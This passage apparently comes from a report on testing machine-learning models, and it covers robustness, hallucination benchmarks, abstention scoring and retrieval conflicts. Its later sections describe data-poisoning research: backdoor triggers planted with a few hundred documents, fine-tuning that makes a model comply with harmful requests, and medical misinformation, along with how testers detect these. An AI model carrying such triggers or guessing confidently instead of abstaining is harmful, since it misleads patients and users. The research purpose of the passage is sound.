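If standard models that score 80% on the old test usually score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points. A model's resistance to artificially damaged inputs predicted little or none of this advantage. Most techniques for making models robust didn't help with natural changes, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

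More recent results are mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares how models that identify objects in street scenes score on artificially damaged pictures and on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.759 |
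| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that artificial damage is a reliable substitute for real damage overall, though not for every condition. But they correlated raw scores, and models that are better in general tend to score higher on both the artificial and the real tests. Taori and colleagues removed that effect, which may explain much of the disagreement. Artificial tests can help the hospital choose between models, but they are poor evidence that a technique that helps a model resist artificial faults will also help with real ones.

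Tests can also become less informative when models have already trained on the faults they use. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that models trained on pictures from the web have already seen distortions used in ImageNet-C, such as blur and compression, so a high score may reflect familiarity. They made six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller ones, and tested 58 models. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied more between models. Similarly, if a model was trained on a hospital archive full of blank kidney tests, passing a test with blank kidney results shows only that it can handle that fault, not that it will cope with a new one.

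The length of training also affects how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small image classifiers to imitate part of another model. Classifiers that stopped training when accuracy levelled off kept less of that accuracy on sketches and other unfamiliar pictures than those that continued. Stopping early can limit the harm from wrong labels, but a hospital that does this should also test the model on patients unlike those in the training data.

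### Another site and a later year

The most convincing test uses real data collected under different conditions from the training data. Koh and colleagues assembled ten data sets with naturally occurring differences, such as a new hospital, country, camera or year. A model that finds tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 70.3% of the time on slides from a new hospital. On satellite pictures taken in later years than the training data, accuracy in the region with the worst results was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% when the training data included pictures from the later period.

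These figures don't show how often performance drops at a new site, because the researchers chose data sets with large drops. They also found real changes that caused no appreciable drop, including some between cities and between groups of customers. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested recent pretrained models on three tables with natural changes. All the models got worse, by between 0.003 and 0.060.

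A model may score lower at a new site because the patients there are harder to predict, even if it transfers well. Suppose the hospital's model is right for 91% of patients at the main site and 84% at the rural clinic. The hospital replaces some of the main-site training records with clinic records and retrains the model, which is now right for 86% of other clinic patients. The model's unfamiliarity with clinic patients accounts for about two points of the seven-point gap, and the rest is probably due to harder cases. Koh and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison when there are enough records from the new site.

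The clinic's labels need checking too. If the clinic counts readmissions to any hospital and the main site counts only readmissions to its own, some of the drop in the model's score comes from the difference in definitions. If both sites use the same flawed script to label readmissions, the model may score well at the clinic by repeating the script's error.

Testing on a later period is easier, because the hospital can use its own records. It trains the model on discharges up to the end of 2024 and tests it on those from 2025. A random split would mix the two years, so the model would train on some patients discharged after the home visits began, which it could not have done in real use. The hospital should leave a gap of at least 30 days between the two sets, because a patient discharged on 31 December has no final label until the end of January.

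Both tests will eventually stop being valid, so the hospital must also watch for changes once the model is in use. If the hospital keeps adjusting the model until its score on the clinic's patients improves, those patients no longer provide an independent test.

### Faults that someone chooses

The tests so far measure average performance under accidental faults. An adversarial test measures the worst case by searching for the small change that does the most damage to each prediction. Suppose staff may record up to three optional diagnosis codes per patient. Adding codes at random changes the model's answer for 3% of patients, but trying every combination for each patient shows that the answer can be changed for 40%. The first figure is an estimate of how often careless coding will affect predictions, and the second of how many predictions could be manipulated by someone with a motive, such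 as a clinic that gets an extra nurse for every patient the model flags.

Features that an attacker can easily disrupt may still hold up under blur or compression, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) therefore runs both tests on medical images. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since a better search might succeed. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences.

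Protection against attackers can also reduce accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist adversarial changes on near-identical frames of video, scoring each model on its worst frame. On one set of videos, these models scored 6.7 points higher than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that, among models of one common design, they still scored 8.5 points lower than the standard version. If nobody has both the motive and the access to manipulate the hospital's records, the hospital would do better with the standard model.

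## Testing the factual accuracy of language models

A language model writes sentences, so a tester has to identify the claims in a reply before checking whether they are true. The readmission model doesn't need this step because it gives one of two answers, which a tester can compare with a label.

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Predicting the next token does not involve checking that the sentence is true. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. In post-training, they adjust it again to give more useful answers. Many products also use retrieval, which means searching for relevant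 documents and adding them to the question.

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Its false statements can be of three kinds:

- It repeats a falsehood from its training text, such as an outdated warning that hundreds of web pages still carry.
- It invents a claim, such as the result of a study that nobody carried out.
- It contradicts a document that came with the question. For example, the leaflet says two tablets a day and the reply says three.

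Asking a model the same question several times helps to distinguish falsehoods it learned from ones it invented. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes inventions as arbitrary or inconsistent from one reply to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that learned a falsehood from hundreds of pages will usually repeat it each time.

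Writers call many of these errors hallucinations, but they don't all define the term the same way. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in one well-known theory, a fact is whatever the training text contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia isn't hallucinating when it repeats a mistake from there. A test built on that definition would miss the errors that poor training data causes most directly.

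### Short questions with one answer

The simplest test is a set of questions that each have one short, checkable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) recommends questions whose answer is a name, number or term, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. It also recommends asking about facts that don't change or including a date in the question. For example, asking "Who was the US president in 1995?" instead of "Who is the US president?" avoids having to update the answer key when the president changes.

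*The FACTS Leaderboard* also requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so each fact was probably in the model's training data. The test therefore measures recall well but truth less well. Where Wikipedia is wrong, the test rewards models that repeat the error, as the hospital's archive does. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports wrong reference answers in SimpleQA and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

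Usually another language model reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then picks one of the three grades. A program that looks for the reference answer in the reply is cheaper, but it may reject "Bombay" when the reference answer is "Mumbai". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared both kinds of grader with carefully checked labels on 240 replies. The language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies, and the matching program on 83.8%.

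Much of the difficulty was in recognising abstentions. More than a third of the replies that Moon's main grader counted as abstentions had no abstention in the first sentence, where the matching program looked. For one model, the main grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the matching program counted 1%. Even a grader that is right 97% of the time can reverse the order of two models whose scores differ by a point or two, if it grades one model's style of answer more leniently. Testers should therefore have people check a random sample of each model's replies.

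### Long answers, claim by claim

A reply of several paragraphs may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. The usual method splits the reply into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, looks for evidence, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and died in Paris" makes five claims: her birthplace, her birth year, two prizes and her place of death. The last is false, because she died in a sanatorium in the French Alps, so the sentence scores 80%.

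Alternatively, the tester can count the whole reply as wrong if it contains any falsehood, as Kalai and colleagues do in their theory. This is much stricter for long replies. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, a reply with 40 claims has a 45% chance of being free of errors. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes a legal test with a similar rule. Work gets no credit if it contains a material claim that the source documents don't support, even if it meets every criterion.

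Splitting a reply into separate claims can introduce errors. "The patient stopped the drug because of a rash" might become "the patient stopped the drug" and "the patient had a rash". Both could be true even if the rash came a month later. The search for evidence can also miss support for a true claim, or find a page that repeats the model's error. A score based only on the claims made doesn't account for what the reply left out, so a model can improve its score by writing less.

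When most claims are true, a checker that wrongly flags even a small share of them can make a model look much less accurate than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and the checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the true ones. It will flag 45 false claims and about 48 true ones, so the model's error rate will appear to be 9.3% instead of 5%. People can check a random sample of claims and use the results to correct the total for the checker's mistakes, as the hospital did when it used phone calls to correct cheap labels.

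In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life to avoid uncertainty about the evidence. The best language-model judges identified known errors with an F1 of 0.93. This is a good result, but it comes from a single biography, and testers rarely have such a reliable reference.

### The same question in different words

A tester can also ask a question in several ways and compare the answers, which can expose errors without an answer key. The grader has to decide whether the answers really conflict. For example, "1997" and "the late nineties" do not. Answers may also differ because a careless rewording changed the question.

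In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on six open models by changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Only 62% of the answers that were right in the original order were right in all three orders they tried. Some of the other 38% were probably lucky guesses, so a single correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

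Consistency does not prove that an answer is true. A model trained on many sources that call Sydney the capital of Australia could give that wrong answer however the question is worded.

### Scoring wrong answers and abstentions

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Right when it answered | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
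| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 85% | 45 |

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, while model B answers 55 correctly, gets 10 wrong and leaves 35 unanswered. A is more accurate, but B scores higher if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. If a wrong answer loses L points, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 55 − 10L, so B leads whenever the penalty is more than a sixth of a point. With a penalty of nine points, both score below zero, and a model that never answers scores higher than either.

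AA-Omniscience tests models with questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, with 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score, with 54 to Fable's 46.

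Fable's figures imply that it got 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that Carbon got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none on about 37%. If each wrong answer deducted three points, Carbon would score roughly 45 and Fable 2. If the penalty were less than about half a point, Fable would score higher.

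A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) warns that a model that abstains too often is of little use, and suggests that abstentions should tell users where to find reliable information.

Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, which helps to show whether models have memorised the published ones. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so leaked answers probably haven't raised the scores much.

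### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes false statements likely and that the usual scoring methods stop later training from removing them. They published the argument in 2025 and a revised version in *Nature* in 2026.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors. The model's own probabilities can serve as its answers, with any statement above a certain probability counted as true. If it cannot tell true birthdays from false ones in this test, it will also produce false birthdays when it writes. The mathematical result is

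share of false statements written ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − (number of true statements / number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it should be small after pretraining. The ratio is small too, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model that does no better than chance misjudges half the statements, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be false.

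A model cannot work out facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed. Capital cities appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if some are false. But it applies only to pretrained models. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but benchmark scoring can discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that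 nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four others, and notes that the problem does more harm when developers also train models on a benchmark's questions.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The thresholds for penalties of three and nine points are 75% and 90%. Developers could then no longer object that the test penalized wrong guesses without warning.

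In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, it improved the score at every penalty they tried. This shows that scoring can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how often developers have rejected one for that reason.

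Training experiments support the claim about incentives but suggest that the remedy is harder than changing a formula. *KARL* (2026) found that models rewarded only for right answers stopped abstaining. Existing methods that rewarded abstention reduced accuracy considerably, and in some training runs the model soon abstained on everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had better results with moderate rewards, which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

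Moon's results raise a more basic doubt about whether models follow the rule at all. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. Telling the models to reply only with their answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. A model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often at a higher threshold, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with this instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

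The four leading models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, so Moon's finding may not hold for larger systems. But they still abstained too little, and with penalties of three and nine points, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. Moon recommends checking which questions a model answers at each threshold, as well as how many. If it declines a question at 50% and answers it at 90%, it isn't applying the rule consistently. One model was inconsistent in this way on up to 40% of questions.

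Even a model that follows the rule perfectly will repeat some falsehoods. If hundreds of web pages carried the outdated drug warning, the model may give it a 95% probability of being true, and a penalty below 19 points for a wrong answer would not make it abstain. Whether such probabilities can be trusted depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

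### When the documents are wrong

Retrieval gives the model facts it may not have learned, but the documents can be irrelevant, outdated, contradictory or false. To test this, the tester takes questions that the model answers correctly, adds a bad passage and measures three things:

- the share of questions on which the model keeps its correct answer
- the share on which it adopts the passage's wrong answer
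- where two passages contradict each other, the share on which it reports the conflict

Wang and colleagues did this with 959 multiple-choice questions. One kind asks for a US state's minimum wage on a given date. For California at the start of 2015, the correct passage gives $9. An out-of-scope passage gives the true 2016 figure, $10, and a false passage gives $10 for 2015, so both bad passages support the same wrong option. Each question also has an option for insufficient information. The table gives averages over the six models, for questions that each model got right both with no passage and with the correct passage alone.

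| Passages shown | Kept the correct answer | Adopted the wrong answer | Abstained or chose another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about another date, place or thing | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| False | 18% | 75% | 7% |
| Correct and out-of-scope | 99% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Correct and false | 77% | 21% | 2% |

The correct passage almost cancelled the effect of the out-of-scope one, but the false passage still misled the models on about a fifth of the questions. Order made a large difference. Models adopted the false answer on 4% of questions when the correct passage came first and 38% when the false one did. A search engine that ranks a false page first could therefore do much more harm than one that ranks it second. (The first passage was also the closest to the question, so the experiment can't tell which of the two explains the result.)

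When the correct and false passages contradicted each other, the models chose "insufficient information" on only 1.7% of questions. Instructing them to use only applicable passages, and to abstain if the passages conflicted, raised this to 44%. But the instruction also lowered their accuracy from 99% to 91% when they were given only the correct passage.

The models also sometimes chose the wrong answer when they could recognise that a passage didn't apply. In a separate test, they correctly identified 62% of the out-of-scope passages, but they had chosen the wrong answer on 20% of the questions that came with those correctly identified passages.

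Some of the answers that models appeared to abandon may have been guesses. When Wang and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all three option orders, the share misled by a false passage fell from 71% to 55% on a subset of 200 questions, and the share misled by an out-of-scope one fell from 28% to 18%. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in those that had it, so the figures don't describe the best current systems. Real documents are harder in one respect, because each passage in the experiment made a single claim and stated its date or place outright. The researchers cite 2025 work that found irrelevant passages can also distract models, but their own experiment included none.

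The results also depend on what the tester wants the model to do. A model that follows its documents will give a false answer when its only document is false, but one that corrects documents from memory will sometimes reject a correct one. A hospital assistant should probably follow the current drug leaflet over its training text, but point out when two leaflets disagree. The hospital has to decide this before grading, or it will count the same reply as a success in one test and a failure in another.

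The hospital can then build a test from its own leaflets by changing one fact in each copy, such as the dose. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists three checks for the altered copy. Its answer must differ from the true one, it must sound believable, and nothing in the text may reveal that it is false. The hospital should also include genuine old leaflets, show each pair in both orders, and let the model write its answer freely instead of choosing from a list, because a patient who asks about a dose won't offer "insufficient information" as a choice.

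## Detecting harm from false, planted or machine-written training text

The hospital can read the leaflets it gives its medicines assistant, but not the text that the developer used to train the assistant's language model. Developers can't read all of that text either. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of such large data sets impractical and prohibitively expensive. Testers therefore usually have to look for the damage in the finished model.

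A general knowledge test is a poor way to detect harm limited to one topic or trigger phrase. If one question in a thousand is about vaccines, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, that is about four answers. The margin of error for a model that gets half the questions right is much larger, at about 1.5 percentage points either way. If the damage appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, the score won't change, because no test question contains that phrase.

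### Hidden triggers

Someone who can add documents to the training data may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than their percentage of the data.

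The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each poisoned document had an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

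To measure the effect, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. A hundred documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, and perplexity then rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

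The number of poisoned examples again mattered most when the researchers planted a different behaviour, making a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after a trigger. They also used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, to teach a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often this worked.

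A likely explanation is that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't change what the model learns about it. For a common topic, the training text also contains many true statements that counteract a falsehood, so 250 false articles about vaccines might have much less effect.

Gibberish is also a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the post-training that commercial models go through. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

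The language-switching and fine-tuning experiments are discouraging for testers because the models behaved normally without the trigger, and mostly did so even when the prompt contained a similar phrase. The researchers could measure the damage only because they had chosen the trigger themselves.

### Medical misinformation

False training text can do harm without any trigger. Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers started with the Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had a language model write false articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered text made more false claims about the targeted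 topics and more harmful claims about other medical subjects.

Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes researchers who made a much smaller change. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. Standard tests did not reveal the damage, as the damaged models did about as well on all five medical benchmarks as models trained on the original text.

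This effect looks far weaker than the gibberish one, although it took eight times as many documents. The two experiments used different measures, but one would expect this difference if false claims about vaccines compete with true ones. The New York team estimated that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 false articles, assuming that the harm depends on the share of false text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents matters for triggers. Neither experiment shows which rule applies to ordinary falsehoods in larger models.

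*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with targeted tests more directly. The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on notes about 1,000 patients, paired with either normal or harmful advice, and tested them on notes about 200 others. Each cell below gives the result after normal fine-tuning, then after harmful fine-tuning. The last three columns are scores on standard sets of medical questions.

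| Advice that the researchers changed | Effect on that advice | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Recommends the vaccine: 99.5%, 20.4% | 81.9%, 78.9% | 73.6%, 69.9% | 64.3%, 62.3% |
| Medicines | Recommends a dangerous combination: 0.5%, 60.2% | 80.8%, 80.2% | 73.1%, 71.7% | 67.7%, 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | Recommends an MRI scan: 45.5%, 97.0% | 80.2%, 81.5% | 72.4%, 72.7% | 61.6%, 64.3% |

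Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as similar, but judging by the standard errors they report, the 3.7-point fall on MedMCQA and the 6.5-point fall on PubMedQA are probably not due to chance. Even so, a hospital that relied on falling scores to detect harm would have missed the third model. After harmful fine-tuning, that model recommended MRI scans for nearly everyone but scored slightly higher on all three benchmarks.

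### Falsehoods seeded on the web

The best-documented attempt to seed models with falsehoods involves Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has 150 sites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza (2025). The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that human readers were not the main target. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, came to a similar view and named the tactic "LLM grooming", but in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* they wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

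NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of answers and gave no real response in 18.22%.

Chatbots repeated the stories in early 2025, but that does not prove that the network had altered their training. A chatbot that searches the web may have found the page when NewsGuard asked the question. It may also have learned the story from the state media that the network copied. The 33% also can't be used to estimate how often chatbots repeat falsehoods in general, since the test covered only 15 stories, all chosen because the network had spread them.

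Chatbots do much better with famous falsehoods. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eleven vaccination myths. The models rejected every myth, even when the user claimed to be a convinced believer. But well-known myths are an easier test than an obscure story that appears on 150 sites and is rebutted on none, because the web is full of rebuttals of them.

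### Training on machine-written text

Language models now write much of the text that developers may collect to train later models. Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model trained only on the previous model's output, quality deteriorated from one generation to the next. They named this decline "model collapse" in 2023, and *Nature* published their work in 2024.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model estimates the average length of a hospital stay from 1,000 real records, then generates 1,000 artificial records at random from a distribution with that average. A second model does the same using the artificial records, and so on. Each later estimate keeps the previous one's error and adds a new one. The table shows the variance of the estimate (its average squared error), with the first model's set to 1.

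| Generation | Only the newest artificial records | All records so far, real and artificial | The same number of records, all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

When each generation of artificial data replaces the earlier data, the error grows without limit. When the data accumulate instead, generation k adds only 1/k² to the variance, because the new records are a shrinking share of the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also found that collapse no longer occurred when artificial data accumulated alongside the real data.

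*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It argues that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the artificial share shrinks to almost nothing, and that it can be worse in larger models. The dispute is largely about definitions, as *Position* (2025) points out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether the error keeps growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares the mixture with the same quantity of real data. Both are right in the example above, where the accumulated records give a variance of 1.55 after ten generations, which is stable but more than 15 times what 10,000 real records would give.

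Later work agrees that models collapse if artificial data replace all the real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that this is inevitable for a simple statistical model, and argues that keeping even 1% of the real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also recommends keeping real data, but warns that even a small proportion of artificial data can cause some collapse. These results don't measure how much machine-written text has harmed current models, whose developers mix and filter their data and add new human text.

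A developer can measure the harm from machine-written text with two comparisons. Adding it to a fixed amount of human text shows whether it does harm. Replacing some of the human text with the same amount of machine-written text shows whether the replacement is worse than the original. Both tests should score the models on human-written text and include questions about rare facts, because those can disappear first. If one record in 1,000 mentions a rare drug reaction, a batch of 1,000 machine-written records has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that batch would never learn about the reaction, and its average score would barely change.

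### Questions about the suspect topic

When testers know which topic may be affected, they can write enough questions about it to detect any damage. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* introduces one such question set, VaxEval, and warns that high scores on medical exams don't guarantee reliable answers for the public. Some questions should be open-ended requests for advice. A sample of 200 patients was enough for Yang and colleagues to see vaccine recommendations fall from 99.5% to 20.4%.

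Testers need many more answers to detect smaller effects. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers 10% of the time. If the 4.8% increase in the New York experiment means 4.8 percentage points, the rate rises to 14.8%, and testers would need about 360 answers from each model for the difference to exceed the margin of error. If it means 4.8% of the original 10%, the rate rises to 10.48%, and they would need about 31,000 from each.

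A tester can't tell from a cluster of wrong answers what caused them. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* found that models made the most mistakes about COVID-19 vaccines and children, and suggests that misinformation on Polish websites may be responsible. This is a guess, because the study had no model trained without those websites for comparison. The errors may not come from training at all. Yang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88% to 6% by adding hidden instructions to the prompt, so a tester should check the prompt and any retrieved documents first.

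### Training without the suspect source

The most direct way to test whether a source caused the errors is to retrain the model without it. The tester keeps every other setting the same, repeats the training with several seeds, and asks both versions the same questions. A third version, trained with an equal amount of random text removed, shows how much the scores change for reasons unrelated to the source.

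The measured harm can depend heavily on which version of the model is used for comparison. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the open model Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to 8% of patients before any fine-tuning and to 2% after harmful fine-tuning, a small drop. After fine-tuning on normal answers instead, it recommended the vaccine to 87%, about 85 points more than after harmful fine-tuning.

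A hospital can afford this comparison if it fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples. Only the developer can do it for pretraining, and for the largest models the cost would be enormous. If the concern is a trigger, a smaller model may be an acceptable substitute, since about the same number of documents was enough to plant one at every model size Souly and colleagues tried. The comparison can also miss a source's influence if the same falsehood appears elsewhere in the training data. For example, removing the Pravda sites would leave the state media articles they copied.

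### Checking claims against a knowledge base

Alber and colleagues also built a program that picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and looks up the relations between them in a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which drug treats which disease. The program works without information about where a falsehood came from. NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the damaged models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives its F1 score as 85.7%. Together, these figures imply a precision of about 80%.

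If half the passages in the test were harmful, the program must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the sound ones. In ordinary use, where perhaps 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, it would catch 92 of those and wrongly flag about 2,200 sound ones. It would be more useful for comparing two models, or for choosing answers for a pharmacist to read, than for blocking answers automatically.

The program can only check relations that the graph covers. It might confirm that a drug treats a disease but miss that the answer gives ten times the correct dose or leaves out a fatal interaction. The graph also has to be current, because medical literature still contains treatments that doctors have abandoned.

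### Searching for a trigger

None of these checks will find a backdoor unless a question contains the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one that does.

Rewording each prompt and comparing the answers can help detect a backdoor that depends on exact wording. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the success of their fine-tuning attack by 43% on average for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama-3.3 70B. When they included paraphrased prompts in the harmful training data, the reduction shrank to 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

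Other methods examine the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner did less well on six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, where the output varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of them.

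A search may also come close to a hidden trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a specially punctuated form of the word "deployment". The search ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. A tester who tried only those phrases might wrongly clear the model, even though the ranking was a good reason to try more variations.

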